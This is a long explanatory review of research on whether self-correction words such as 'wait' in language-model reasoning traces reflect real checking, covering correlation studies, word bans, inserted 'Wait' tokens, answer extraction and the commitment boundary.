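Having one model answer the same question several times controls for difficulty more cleanly. Nyandwi and colleagues had Qwen3-4B write eight traces for each of 250 MATH-500 problems. For every problem where some traces showed a behavior and others didn't, they subtracted the accuracy of the traces without it from the accuracy of the traces with it, then averaged the differences.

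In this comparison, traces with a self-correction were 27 points more accurate than other traces on the same question in the thinking version of Qwen3-4B (95% confidence interval: 20 to 33 points), and 8 points more accurate in the instruct version. Traces with hypothesis testing were about 5 points more accurate in the thinking version, and expressed uncertainty made no measurable difference.

For comparison, the pooled lift across all the thinking text models was +16.5 points for self-correction and −14.5 for expressed uncertainty. Both lifts are higher when the question is held fixed, as expected if these behaviors appear more often on hard problems. But the pooled figures cover four models and three benchmarks, so part of the difference may come from using only one model and one benchmark. In a similar test on MathVista with a Qwen3 model that reads images, self-correction had a smaller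 advantage of 15 points.

The 27-point difference is the best evidence in the study that a count of self-corrections can be informative. It is also a little surprising, because a trace with no mistakes has nothing to correct and should usually reach the right answer. One explanation is that many traces contain an error that the written corrections repair. Among 4,778 traces in which GPT-4o found at least one reasoning failure, those with a self-correction reached the right answer 39 points more often than those without. This fits the idea that self-correction matters mainly after an error.

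Comparing traces on the same question makes difficulty an unlikely explanation for the whole effect, but it cannot show that removing the correction would have changed the answer. A trace that is already on a promising path may be more likely both to contain a correction and to end correctly. The judge's knowledge of the answer could also add to the difference.

### Changes of approach in a million traces

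d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro reached a much less favorable conclusion about changes of approach. They trained three small models by reinforcement learning: Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. They saved a version of each model every 50 training steps and had every version attempt the same problems eight times at each of four temperatures, settings that control how randomly the software chooses tokens. All three models worked on MATH-500. The smallest also solved cryptic crossword clues and Rush Hour puzzles, in which the player slides vehicles around a crowded grid to free one car.

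A trace counted as containing a shift only if it had a cue, such as "wait" or "actually", and GPT-4o judged that the model had then materially changed its plan. Doubtful cases counted as no shift. Of more than a million traces, 6.31% contained a shift. This method missed changes of plan without a cue, so the true rate could be higher.

Their stricter "aha" events apply to a pair of a problem and a saved version of the model, not to a single trace, and depend on three thresholds, each normally one eighth. Every earlier version must have solved the problem in less than a fraction δ₁ of its attempts and shifted in less than a fraction δ₂. For the current version, P(correct | shift) − P(correct) must exceed δ₃. Even with looser thresholds, only 92 of 16,000 pairs qualified for the smallest model on mathematics at the highest temperature. The average gain in those pairs was 1.2 points, with a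 confidence interval that included zero. Some qualifying events may be due to chance, because in printed examples only one of the eight attempts contained a shift, and that attempt was the only correct one.

For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, traces with an ordinary shift were correct 2.57% of the time, compared with 16.44% for traces without one. This gap is an example of the pooling problem, because about 83% of the shifted traces came from Rush Hour, which the model almost never solved with or without a shift. On crosswords, shifted traces were more accurate, at 20.1% against 9.6%, although the advantage was no longer statistically significant once the analysis controlled for the clue and the temperature.

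The mathematics result holds up better. Shifted traces were right 14.4% of the time, compared with 32.7% for the others. Controlling for the problem and the temperature reduced the gap from 18.4 points to 8.3, so difficulty seems to account for roughly half of it. The two larger models showed the same pattern, with gaps of 8.3 and 5.3 points after similar controls. Shifts did not become helpful later in training either.

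### Why the shifts may have looked so bad

This conclusion may not hold for other reasoning models, because the experiment used small models and modest training. On MATH-500, 950 training steps raised the smallest model's accuracy only from 31% to 35%, so there was little improvement that a new habit of rethinking could have caused.

The crossword prompt also told the model to begin again with "Wait, we need to reconsider" if a check failed, and the Rush Hour prompt told it to repeat its reasoning until the solution was correct. Rush Hour had the highest shift rate, 14.3%, compared with 2.6% for mathematics and 1.2% for crosswords. The model almost never found a correct Rush Hour solution, so the high rate may partly be due to it following the instruction to keep trying.

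Finally, the mathematics prompt set a 750-token limit. A model that abandons one method halfway has little room to finish another, so a shift could lower accuracy under this limit even if it would have helped in a longer trace. The limit may also have affected the comparison with DeepSeek-R1, which normally writes at length. R1 got only 54.3% of its MATH-500 traces right when it didn't shift and 20.4% when it did. R1's rate of shifts on this benchmark is also uncertain, because the paper's main text gives no more than 0.25% and a detailed table gives about 5%.

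d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also tested what happens when someone else prompts the model to reconsider. They had the model answer once, then queried it again with the same settings and added: "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." Across all the MATH-500 traces from the smallest model, accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%, a gain of 8.41 points. The second attempt repaired 50,574 wrong answers and spoiled 23,500 right ones. Crosswords gained less than half a point, and Rush Hour gained almost nothing.

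The evidence is mixed on whether the gain was larger when the model had been uncertain. The researchers measured uncertainty by entropy, which is high when the model spreads probability over many possible next tokens. In a larger set of mathematics traces, the fifth with the highest entropy gained 15.4 points and the rest gained 5.8. However, the high-entropy traces started from a lower accuracy, 19.7% against 35.9%, so more of their answers could be corrected. A regression that controlled for the first answer and the problem found almost no link between entropy and success on the second attempt, but a smaller test with three other wordings of the cue found a strong link.

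It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from reconsidering. The reported comparison has no second attempt without the cue, so some of the gain may come from trying again. Results also varied by model, with Qwen2.5-7B gaining 6.0 points on a subset of the mathematics traces and Llama 3.1-8B losing 4.2. At most, the experiment shows that asking some models to reconsider can help even when their own changes of approach are associated with worse answers.

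### Behaviors that help a model learn

Counts can also help predict how a model will respond to training. In early 2025, Gandhi and colleagues compared Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, two models of similar size, on the number puzzle Countdown. A player might have to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, and one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with low scores and went through the same 250 steps of reinforcement learning. Around step 30, Qwen's responses grew much longer and its accuracy began to climb. Qwen finished at about 60% accuracy and Llama at about 30%.

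Even before reinforcement learning, Qwen wrote more verification, backtracking, subgoal setting and backward chaining than Llama. To test whether this mattered, Gandhi and colleagues primed Llama with a small amount of fine-tuning on example solutions from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each set of examples showed backtracking, either alone or with other behaviors. After priming, Llama improved substantially under reinforcement learning and could match or exceed Qwen.

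Two controls tested whether longer traces alone were enough. One used empty example traces, and the other used placeholder tokens to match the length of the examples showing all four behaviors. With either, Llama reached only about 30% to 35%, close to its result without priming. In another variant, every example showed the desired behaviors but ended in a wrong answer. Llama did just as well with these examples as with correct solutions.

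This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the examples and saw a change in what the model later learned, but it doesn't show which part of the examples was responsible. A written check in Countdown usually contains both a calculation and a judgment about the result, while placeholder tokens contain neither. Llama's later learning may have depended on a habit of checking, or only on writing out trial calculations. An example with a wrong final answer can still contain a lot of useful arithmetic.

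Gandhi and colleagues also tested a broader range of material. They selected mathematical web pages rich in the four behaviors, had a model rewrite them as questions with worked reasoning, and continued Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of the result. Llama then improved on Countdown about as much as Qwen had. A matched set of pages with few of the behaviors led to only limited improvement.

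When the examples had shown all four behaviors, reinforcement learning increased backtracking and verification and reduced subgoal setting and backward chaining. But subgoal setting persisted when the examples had paired it only with backtracking, and so did backward chaining. How often a behavior appears after training therefore depends partly on which other behaviors the model can use instead.

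### Why a pattern spreads during training

Models can learn to write text that looks like deliberation before any reinforcement learning. Nyandwi and colleagues examined two versions of OLMo-3, an open model, after supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns to imitate example responses. The version meant to become a thinking model corrected itself in 34.5% of traces, compared with 1.0% for the instruct version. Both started from the same base model, so the difference must come from the fine-tuning, most plausibly from the examples they imitated.

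Reinforcement learning can then make a pattern more common by changing where the model uses it. *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) demonstrated this with an arithmetic task designed so that the model could not rely on familiar methods. Each problem replaced the numbers 0 to 10 with arbitrary symbols and used arithmetic that wraps around at 11.

The problems came in two types. In an evaluation problem, the solver has to find the result of a series of operations on a given starting value, while in an inversion problem the result is given and the starting value is unknown. In ordinary arithmetic, "take 4, add 3 and double it" is an evaluation problem, and "a number plus 3, doubled, is 14" is an inversion problem. Working forward suits the first, and working backward suits the second, where halving 14 gives 7 and subtracting 3 gives 4.

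The researchers fine-tuned copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on forward solutions only, backward solutions only, or a random mixture of the two. All the copies scored about 80% on short problems. Those trained on one method were nearly perfect on the problems that suited it and much weaker on the others. Those trained on both used either method at random, so they often used one that didn't suit the problem.

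During reinforcement learning on longer problems, a copy's accuracy leveled off at about 60% with only forward reasoning and about 50% with only backward reasoning, but rose to at least 95% with both. Most of this improvement came from learning which method to use on which problem, and less came from carrying out the methods more accurately.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues then used training sets that were 50%, 75% or 90% evaluation problems. Forward reasoning came to make up a nearly matching share of each model's traces, and accuracy was nearly perfect in every case. The models had learned the same rule and were applying it to different sets of problems, but someone who counted only forward solutions might conclude that the third model had come to prefer forward reasoning far more than the first.

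The researchers suggest that the rise of backtracking and "aha moments" in models such as DeepSeek-R1 could have a similar cause. If training includes many problems where backtracking helps, the model will backtrack more often overall, even if it has not become better at backtracking. Their experiments do not test this directly, because they used one small model, an artificial task and two methods that the researchers had taught it. A fairer comparison of counts before and after training would use the same problems both times and report each type separately.

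## Removing and adding the words

Comparing finished traces cannot show whether "wait" contributes to an answer, because the model determines when the word appears. Since early 2025, several groups have controlled this themselves by blocking or inserting reflection markers such as "wait". The effects on accuracy are mixed, but models usually keep checking their work when these words are blocked.

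### How to ban a word

Before a model picks its next token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score z. The software turns these scores into probabilities:

p(v) = exp(z_v) / Σ_u exp(z_u)

Token suppression sets the score of a banned token to minus infinity. Since exp(−∞) is 0, the model can never pick that token, and the other probabilities grow in proportion. If "Wait" had a probability of 50%, "So" 30% and "The" 20%, banning "Wait" would raise "So" to 60% and "The" to 40%. When a banned word spans several tokens, the software blocks only the last token, and only right after the others have appeared, so other words can still use the same tokens.

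Prompt suppression adds an instruction without changing the scores. Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026) tried both methods in *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*. They prompted the model to reason in formal, objective language and to avoid a list of expressions, including "aha" and "maybe". Such an instruction can change the style of a whole trace, and the model may not follow it. On one benchmark, the prompt sometimes made "wait" more frequent.

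### Mixed results for accuracy

Yu and colleagues tested two distilled models, small Qwen models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's traces. They used 6,510 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks; 12,032 exam questions from MMLU-Pro; the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME; and 1,319 grade-school word problems from GSM8K. For each case, the table gives pass@1, the percentage of problems the model solves on its first attempt, and pass@16, the percentage it solves at least once in 16 attempts.

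| Model and condition | BIG-Bench Hard | MMLU-Pro | AIME 2024 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, no suppression | 28.0 / 64.5 | 7.7 / 37.8 | 15.1 / 35.3 | 78.6 / 95.9 |
| 1.5B, prompt suppression | 33.1 / 81.3 | 9.4 / 43.4 | 6.7 / 40.0 | 78.2 / 96.0 |
| 1.5B, token suppression | 28.5 / 64.2 | 8.9 / 38.8 | 10.1 / 36.3 | 75.6 / 95.1 |
| 7B, no suppression | 63.7 / 90.9 | 38.7 / 70.1 | 21.6 / 48.1 | 91.2 / 97.3 |
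| 7B, prompt suppression | 61.6 / 91.1 | 32.7 / 70.2 | 23.3 / 46.7 | 87.7 / 98.0 |
| 7B, token suppression | 66.0 / 91.5 | 41.5 / 72.0 | 23.4 / 58.8 | 89.5 / 98.3 |

The results are mixed, even on AIME alone. Token suppression raised the 7B model's pass@16 from 48.1% to 58.8%, but the 1.5B model's pass@1 fell from 15.1% to 10.1% under token suppression and to 6.7% under prompt suppression. With only 30 problems, the 7B gain amounts to about three of them. The chance of succeeding at least once in two attempts is at most twice the chance of succeeding in one, so the 1.5B model's pass@1 of 6.7% and pass@2 of 23.3% cannot both be close to the true rates.

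Yu and colleagues conclude that the markers are not uniformly necessary, which seems right. They also argue that the effects are specific to the markers, because suppressing other words generally gave a lower pass@1. One control used random words such as "near" and "large", and the other used words about as frequent as the markers. The results support a weaker conclusion than the one Yu and colleagues draw. Suppressing the markers by prompt raised the 1.5B model's score on BIG-Bench Hard by 5.1 points, but a prompt that listed random words raised it by 4.4. On AIME, suppressing the tokens of equally frequent words cut the same model's pass@1 to 10.0%, almost exactly as much as suppressing the markers did. The control lists also include words useful in mathematics, such as "number", "total" and "result", so the model may score lower under a control because it needed those words.

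### The word list and the length limit

The marker list came from words that often open reflective sentences. It includes "wait", "hmm" and "oops", but also "I", "we", "let", "using" and "consider". Blocking these words therefore restricts more than expressions of doubt, because the model also can't write ordinary setup such as "let x be the number of apples". The list leaves out "but", "actually", "check", "verify" and "mistake", all of which can introduce a correction.

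Yu and colleagues also stopped every response at 4,096 tokens. Larger reasoning models average well over 12,000 tokens on AIME problems, so this limit probably cut off many traces before they reached an answer. The 1.5B model's score of 7.7% on MMLU-Pro also suggests this, since most questions there have ten options and random guessing would score about 10%. Under such a limit, anything that shortens a trace can raise accuracy just by letting the model finish.

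The limit also makes the pass@16 results harder to interpret. Yu and colleagues argue that if the markers were necessary, suppressing them should make correct solutions harder to find even with many attempts. But on a multiple-choice question, a model can raise its chance of being right at least once by varying its answers. Random guessing among ten options would succeed at least once in 16 tries 81% of the time. Some of the gains at pass@16 may therefore come from more responses reaching an answer, or from more varied guesses.

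### Checking without the markers

To find out whether the models still reflected, Yu and colleagues had an LLM judge, GPT-5.4-mini, check the responses for verification or revision before or after the model reached an answer. The judge did not count mere expressions of confidence or doubt. Under token suppression, many of the 7B model's responses on BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU-Pro still contained verification or revision. In one GSM8K response that used none of the banned words, the model found a contradiction, reread the problem and replaced 170 with 350 because it had left out the sister's apples.

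On GSM8K, prompt suppression removed reflection from most of the 7B model's responses that had contained it, while token suppression removed it from almost none. Pass@1 fell by 3.5 points under prompt suppression and by 1.7 under token suppression, which is consistent with the checks improving accuracy. This evidence is weak, however, because the prompt changed the style of the whole response, and pass@16 rose slightly under both methods.

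### NoWait and later bans

In *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (June 2025), Wang, Feng and colleagues introduced NoWait, the best-known earlier ban, to save tokens. They chose 17 words frequent in the traces of the reasoning model QwQ-32B, including "wait", "but", "check", "verify" and "another". They then blocked every token containing one of these strings, after removing unreasonable matches such as "Ohio" by hand. The limit was a generous 32,768 tokens.

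With the words blocked, QwQ-32B's accuracy on the 2025 AIME rose from 66.67% to 68.00%, and its responses became 31% shorter. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME fell by 2 points. Results for two other models trained with reinforcement learning were similar. Blocking the words did not stop reflection here either. On one problem, Qwen3-32B had originally worked through the same algebra five times. With the words blocked, it discarded a false root and checked its solution in both equations.

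Smaller Qwen3 models, which had learned to reason by distillation, fared much worse. Their losses grew with difficulty, exceeding 5 points on the 2024 AIME and 12 points on the 2025 AIME. Wang and colleagues think such models depend on the structure of the traces they imitated. Yet the distilled 7B model in the later study had a slightly higher pass@1 on AIME under token suppression. The two studies used different models, but two differences between the experiments could also explain the conflict. NoWait blocks more of the words that introduce a check, and its longer limit gives shorter traces less of an advantage.

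Results from other word bans also conflict. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) reports that penalizing eight words, including "wait", "hmm" and "but", barely changed accuracy on MATH-500 and saved about 1,000 tokens per response. In *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information* (2025), the experimenters looked for the points in a trace where the activations carry the most information about the correct answer, and suppressed the tokens that the model tends to write there. Accuracy on mathematics fell clearly, while suppressing other tokens had little or no effect. Words picked this way may affect accuracy more than words picked because they sound reflective. *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026), which proposes a rival method for shortening traces, warns that NoWait's blanket ban can disrupt reasoning.

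Training can remove a marker more gently than a ban, because the model has time to adapt. Kou and colleagues fine-tuned a small mathematics model on 512 correct traces whose sentences opened with "Wait", and the model then wrote the word 7.5 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of reinforcement learning, its accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%, and it never wrote the word in about three million tokens. The word also nearly disappeared in a repeat with a longer token limit, so pressure to write shorter responses does not explain the loss. In OLMo-3, by contrast, a different training recipe raised accuracy from about 52% to 85% while the rate of "wait" more than doubled. Accuracy can evidently improve greatly whether the word becomes rarer or more common.

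### Inserting "Wait"

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (January 2025) added words instead of removing them. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 example reasoning traces. Whenever the model was about to end its reasoning, they blocked the end token and appended "Wait". In their illustration, the model first counts two r's in "raspberry", then recounts after "Wait" and finds three.

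This procedure gives the model both a new word and more room to reason. Muennighoff and colleagues separated the two effects by blocking the end of the trace twice and comparing different added strings with no string.

| Condition | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal ending | 50.0% | 93.0% | 57.6% |
| Continue without a string | 50.0% | 90.2% | 55.1% |
| "Alternatively" | 50.0% | 92.2% | 59.6% |
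| "Hmm" | 50.0% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| "Wait" | 53.3% | 93.0% | 59.6% |

"Wait" had an advantage of only one problem out of 30 on AIME. On GPQA-Diamond, all three words did equally well, each getting nine more questions right out of 198 than continuing without a word. Adding some marker may help a little when a model is made to continue, but these results give almost no reason to prefer one marker to another. With more insertions, AIME accuracy rose to 57% and then leveled off, and blocking the ending too often could send the model into repetitive loops.

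*It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (Wu, 2025) examines what models write after the inserted word. In tests of four other models on AIME problems, between 70% and 99% of answers stayed the same after a first "Wait". After a second, DeepSeek-V3 repeated its previous response word for word 87% of the time, and a distilled 32-billion-parameter model did so 56% of the time. Some responses opened with phrases such as "Let's re-check this" before repeating the same solution. A count of such phrases would include these responses as checks, although the model had only copied its earlier solution. An answer could also change for the worse. Asked whether 9.11 or 9.8 is larger, one model corrected its mistake after the first "Wait" but made it again after the second.

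Results were similar for a newer model. *Budget Internalization* (2026) inserted up to four "Waits" into the traces of a Qwen3.5 model trained to work within about 4,000 tokens. Responses grew by roughly 2,600 to 2,700 tokens on average, but accuracy stopped rising well before the maximum length.

*Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* found that adding a single "wait" could make the word up to 100 times as likely over the next 20 positions. If markers like this have the same effect when the model writes them on its own, ten of them in a trace need not mean ten separate reasons for doubt.

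### More backtracking phrases, no better chemistry

Aneesh and colleagues used instructions and feedback to change indirectly how often their 8-billion-parameter chemistry model wrote backtracking phrases. The model had learned from a teacher model that seldom backtracked. They ran it eight times on each of 5,000 reactions. In one condition, they asked it to consider at least two possible products and to revise if it found a better interpretation.

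After the first stage of training, this instruction raised the rate of backtracking phrases from 0.27 to 0.66 per 1,000 tokens but did not measurably change accuracy. At the two later stages, accuracy was 0.7 and 0.5 points lower with the instruction. Some of the extra phrases may echo the instruction, which contains the word "revise", one of the phrases on the list.

The researchers also extracted the molecules that the model wrote in its traces, which shows more directly whether it explored alternatives. The model moved from one candidate structure to another in 8.0% of traces without the instruction and 7.8% with it. This method misses alternatives that the model describes only in words, but the results give no sign that the extra phrases came with extra candidates.

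Feedback had a stronger effect. Aneesh and colleagues told the model its answer was wrong, even when it was right. Backtracking phrases became 8 to 18 times as frequent as in an ordinary response, and about four times as frequent as after a neutral request to review the answer. After the first stage of training, accuracy was 3.7 points lower than with the neutral request, and after the last stage it was 9.2 points lower. At the last stage, the model changed 32.3% of its correct answers and corrected only 6.4% of its wrong ones.

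The number of backtracking phrases did not track the loss of accuracy either. The model lost the most accuracy at the last stage, although it used fewer of these phrases under the false feedback than it had at the first stage. The false feedback, rather than the phrases, probably caused the losses. Because this model had seen so few examples of revision, the result may not hold for models that have learned to backtrack usefully.

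### What a replaceable word leaves open

In the earlier example of a train that leaves at 9:40 and seems to arrive at 11:75, a model that cannot write "wait" can still write "an hour has 60 minutes, so 11:75 means 12:15" and reach the same answer. Unchanged accuracy under a ban therefore shows that the model could do without the word, but not that checking is useless, because the ban may not have removed any checks.

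Even if the written checks did disappear, the model might have tested its result in its activations, or there might have been no error to find. Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Oops, Wait*, cut traces at successive points and found that the probability of the correct answer often jumps. A "wait" before the jump tends to reopen the reasoning, while one after it tends to recheck an answer the model has already reached. Banning the word removes both kinds, so the model could lose some real corrections but also avoid pointless repetition, and these effects could cancel out.

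A fall in accuracy is also hard to interpret, because the model may have lost useful checks, or the ban may have forced it into unfamiliar phrasing that made its next steps worse. Banning other words as a control helps to separate these explanations only if those words matter as much to the rest of the solution.

The experiments show that a model can correct itself without writing any of the counted markers, and that it can write "Wait, let's re-check" and then copy out the same solution. Testing the claim about checking still requires planted errors, and testing the claim about internal process requires experiments that measure or steer activations.

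## Whether the answer changes after a written check

Models that cannot write "wait" usually keep checking their work, so banning the word reveals little about the checks themselves. Comparing the answer before and after a check is a more direct test. Researchers have tracked answers through a trace either by finding every answer the text states or by interrupting the model and making it answer.

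### Two ways to follow an answer

In candidate-answer extraction, a language model reads a finished trace and records each line that states an answer to the question, right or wrong. Comparing each answer with the next shows whether it changed after the text between them.

Forced answering gets an answer from the model even where the text states none. An experimenter cuts the trace after each sentence in turn, adds the marker that ends the reasoning and a phrase such as "Therefore, the final answer is", and records what the model writes next. A trace of 200 sentences needs 201 runs, including one with no reasoning.

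The trace below is invented. The question is how many minutes a 90-liter tank takes to fill at 12 liters a minute for the first 5 minutes and 6 liters a minute after that.

| Sentence in the trace | Answer in the text | Forced answer |
|---|---|---|
| The first 5 minutes bring in 60 liters. | none | 7.5 |
| That leaves 30 liters, at 6 liters a minute. | none | 10 |
| 30 divided by 6 is 5, and 5 more makes 10 minutes. | 10 | 10 |
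| Wait, let me check: 60 plus 30 is 90, so 10 is right. | 10 | 10 |

Both methods show that the final check didn't change the answer, but forced answering gives the answer one sentence earlier than the other method. This is because the model can do the short remaining arithmetic while it produces the forced answer. A correct forced answer therefore shows that the model can reach the answer from the text so far, but not that it had already worked it out.

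Extraction errs in the other direction, since it misses any answer the model could give but has not yet written. It can also make a trace look more reflective than it is. If a model writes "so the answer is 10" three times in a row, an extractor that records every restatement counts three candidate answers with two "reflections" between them.

### How often the first answer survives

*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) extracted candidate answers from the traces of eight reasoning models with between 7 billion and 685 billion parameters. Each model wrote 3,427 traces on five sets of mathematics problems: the 2024 and 2025 AIME, the AMC (a qualifying contest for the AIME), Olympiad Bench and MATH-500. The study counted the text between two successive candidate answers as a reflection. It didn't count checks before the first answer, so it can't show whether those prevented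 mistakes.

More than 90% of the reflections left the answer unchanged. The share that turned a wrong answer into a right one was mostly below 2%. Human reviewers accepted 94% of a sample of 426 extracted candidate answers, which suggests that the extractor rarely invents answers, but the reviewers did not check how many it misses.

The reflections added a lot of text but improved accuracy only slightly. Qwen3-8B wrote an average of 7,918 tokens up to its first answer and 3,305 after it, and its accuracy rose from 81.2% to 84.7%. The other seven models gained between about 1.5 and 3 points. Models also restated their answers more on easier problems. Magistral-Small, for example, averaged 9.3 candidate answers per trace on MATH-500 but only 3.9 on the 2024 AIME.

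Kang and colleagues then tried stopping Qwen3-8B early. One small model detected candidate answers as they appeared, and another predicted from the problem alone whether more reflection would help. Qwen3-8B had to stop at its third candidate if the prediction was yes, and at its first otherwise. This reduced token use by 24.5% and lowered accuracy by 2.9 points, from 84.7% to 81.8%. The share of wrong answers therefore rose by about a fifth, from 15.3% to 18.2%. Always stopping at the first candidate reduced token use by 29.9% and lowered accuracy by 3.8 points.

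Reflections may be more useful as training material. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned two models on traces cut off after one to six candidate answers, keeping the total number of training tokens equal. Models trained on the longest version scored about 4 points higher than those trained on the shortest, and nearly all of the difference came from better first answers. Showing the models more examples of successful correction did not make them better at correcting themselves. They suggest that long traces help because they show several routes to the same solution.

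### A sound check also changes nothing

It would be a mistake to conclude from the 90% figure that most checks are fake. A shopkeeper who counts the cash twice and gets the same total has really checked it. Suppose that a fraction e of the results a model checks are wrong, and that its checks catch a fraction d of those errors. If a check never spoils a right result, then

share of checks that correct something = e × d

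The share of checks that confirm a result doesn't show how well the checks catch errors. If 5% of results are wrong and the checks catch every error, 5% of checks correct something and 95% confirm the result. The split is the same if 50% of results are wrong and the checks catch only one error in ten.

The useful number is d, and Kang and colleagues' detailed results allow a rough estimate of it for Qwen3-8B. The last column of the table shows the gain in accuracy after the first answer, divided by the share of first answers that were wrong. This is a net figure because the model also changed some right answers to wrong ones.

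| Problems | First answer right | Right when stopped at first answer | Final answer right | Wrong first answers repaired (net) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 81.7% | 77.9% | 82.1% | 2% |
| AIME 2025 | 67.9% | 65.0% | 70.8% | 9% |
| AMC | 91.6% | 90.0% | 92.8% | 14% |
| Olympiad Bench | 72.7% | 76.9% | 80.3% | 28% |
| MATH-500 | 92.2% | 94.4% | 97.4% | 67% |

On MATH-500, 92% of Qwen3-8B's first answers were correct, so even a perfect checker would have changed only the other 8%. The model seems to have corrected about two-thirds of those. On the AIME, it had more errors to correct but corrected very few. One plausible explanation is that the text after the first answer helps the model correct slips on problems it can handle, but helps little when its whole approach is wrong.

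However, some of the repairs may be extraction errors. An extractor can record an unfinished expression as a wrong first answer, and reviewers rejected 6% of candidates, which is close to the share of first answers that were wrong on MATH-500. The middle column gives some evidence of such errors. On MATH-500 and Olympiad Bench, stopping the model at its first answer produced better results than the extracted first answers, so some of the answers marked wrong became correct without further reflection. The full traces did better still, which suggests that the later text also fixed some real mistakes.

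### Checks along the way

Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Verification Dilemma*, studied checks of intermediate results as well as final ones. They had GPT-5 label every step in traces from four models on four mathematics benchmarks. A step counted as reflective only if it explicitly referred to the model's own reasoning, for example by proposing to check or reconsider something. Even under this strict definition, reflective steps often made up about a third or more of a trace. The share was highest on MATH-500, although its problems are easier than the AIME's.

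The researchers divided reflective steps into "rethinks", which change the approach, and "rechecks", which test an earlier result. Rechecks made up 40% to 58% of Qwen3-8B's reflective steps, depending on the benchmark, and roughly 85% to 95% of rechecks confirmed the earlier result.

The instructions to GPT-5 define a check as "unsuccessful" whenever the result stays the same. That label covers both sound checks that confirm a correct result and checks that miss a real error, so the labels can't show how much of the 85% to 95% comes from each.

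Another experiment targeted the rechecks themselves rather than banning the word "wait". Whenever a classifier detected that a model was starting a recheck, the software inserted a sentence into the trace stating that the result needed no further checking. Suppressing every detected recheck shortened the traces of three models by 11% to 13% on average and lowered their accuracy by 1.4 to 2.5 points. Some of the rechecks were evidently useful, although the inserted sentence may itself have done some harm by presenting wrong results as correct.

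Long and colleagues also tried suppressing a recheck only when similar earlier ones had rarely revealed an error. Average accuracy rose by about half a point in two models and fell by 0.9 points in the third, while traces still became 8% to 9% shorter. This suggests that a minority of rechecks are useful and that the kind of calculation being checked helps predict which ones.

### Checks after the answer

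Wrong answers are a fairer test of checking because they contain a mistake to find. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examined the double-checks that DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ write after they first reach an answer. R1's checks corrected only five failed answers, all by changing the format rather than the reasoning. QwQ's checks corrected no wrong answers and changed three right answers to wrong ones. Most of these checks repeated the earlier reasoning and added little that could have exposed a mistake.

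Chen and colleagues took 62 cases in which one of the two models had failed to correct a wrong answer and cut each trace just after that answer. They then prompted the model to reflect more fully by explaining what caused the result, considering alternatives and adjusting its strategy. This produced the right answer in 43 of the 62 cases. The models could therefore solve many of these problems, even though their own checks had not helped. But the request to explain a failure was also a hint that the answer was wrong, and the researchers did not compare it with a plain second attempt.

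These results may also be out of date. In the newer MiniMax-M2, steps in which the model monitors its own reasoning were more common in correct traces than in incorrect ones, which was not true of the older models.

Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *FoE*, are more pessimistic about continuing after a first solution. They compared the first complete solution in a trace with the alternatives that followed. Among cases where at least one solution was wrong, Qwen3-8B's later solutions to 2025 AIME problems corrected a wrong first solution 5.4% of the time and replaced a right one with a wrong one 15.5% of the time. In the remaining 79.1%, both were wrong. Including the cases where both were right would lower all these percentages, but there would still be nearly three right solutions replaced for each wrong one corrected.

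This is hard to reconcile with the net gain of 2.9 points that Kang and colleagues found for the same model on the same competition. The two groups divided traces differently, which may explain part of the conflict. A model can work out a faulty second solution and still give its first answer at the end. That might count as harm if whole solutions are compared, but it would not if only the first and final answers are.

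### The commitment boundary

Forced answering can show when the answer settles, even where the text states no answer. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) applied it after every sentence in traces from three open models: gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 26B. The problems came from MATH-500, the 2025 AIME, GPQA-Diamond and ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles.

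At each cut they measured the model's step confidence, the probability of the most likely token at the start of the forced answer:

p_i = max_v P(v | question, first i sentences, answer phrase)

Here p_0 is the confidence with no reasoning and p_n the confidence after the full trace of n sentences. The commitment boundary i* is the sentence with the largest single jump:

i* = the i for which p_i − p_(i−1) is largest

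In the tank example, suppose confidence is 0.20 with no reasoning, then 0.25, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.96 after each of the four sentences. The largest jump, 0.65, comes at the second sentence, so that sentence is the boundary, even though no answer has appeared in the text yet.

Real traces often have a similarly abrupt jump. In 3,119 traces from gpt-oss-20b, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the second largest. On MATH-500, most of the model's confidence values were near either the level without reasoning or the level after the full trace.

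The boundary's position depended more on the model than on the task. Gemma often reached it after 13% to 23% of the tokens in its trace, depending on the benchmark, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. For Qwen3-14B on MATH-500, a classifier that stopped the model soon after the boundary skipped a median of 48% of the tokens, so the boundary came about halfway through the trace or earlier. The models kept hedging and rechecking after the boundary, but their confidence never fell back below the midpoint between p_0 and p_n.

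Step confidence can also be high when the forced answer differs from the model's final answer. Scalena and colleagues call such an answer a mid-guess if the confidence is above that midpoint. On MATH-500, 1,789 of 4,366 gpt-oss-20b traces (41%) contained at least one mid-guess. Separate attempts at the same problem tended to pass through the same mid-guesses, so the mid-guesses are unlikely to be random noise. The text before the boundary therefore changes answers quite often. Some of the sentences responsible may be written checks, but the study did not count how many.

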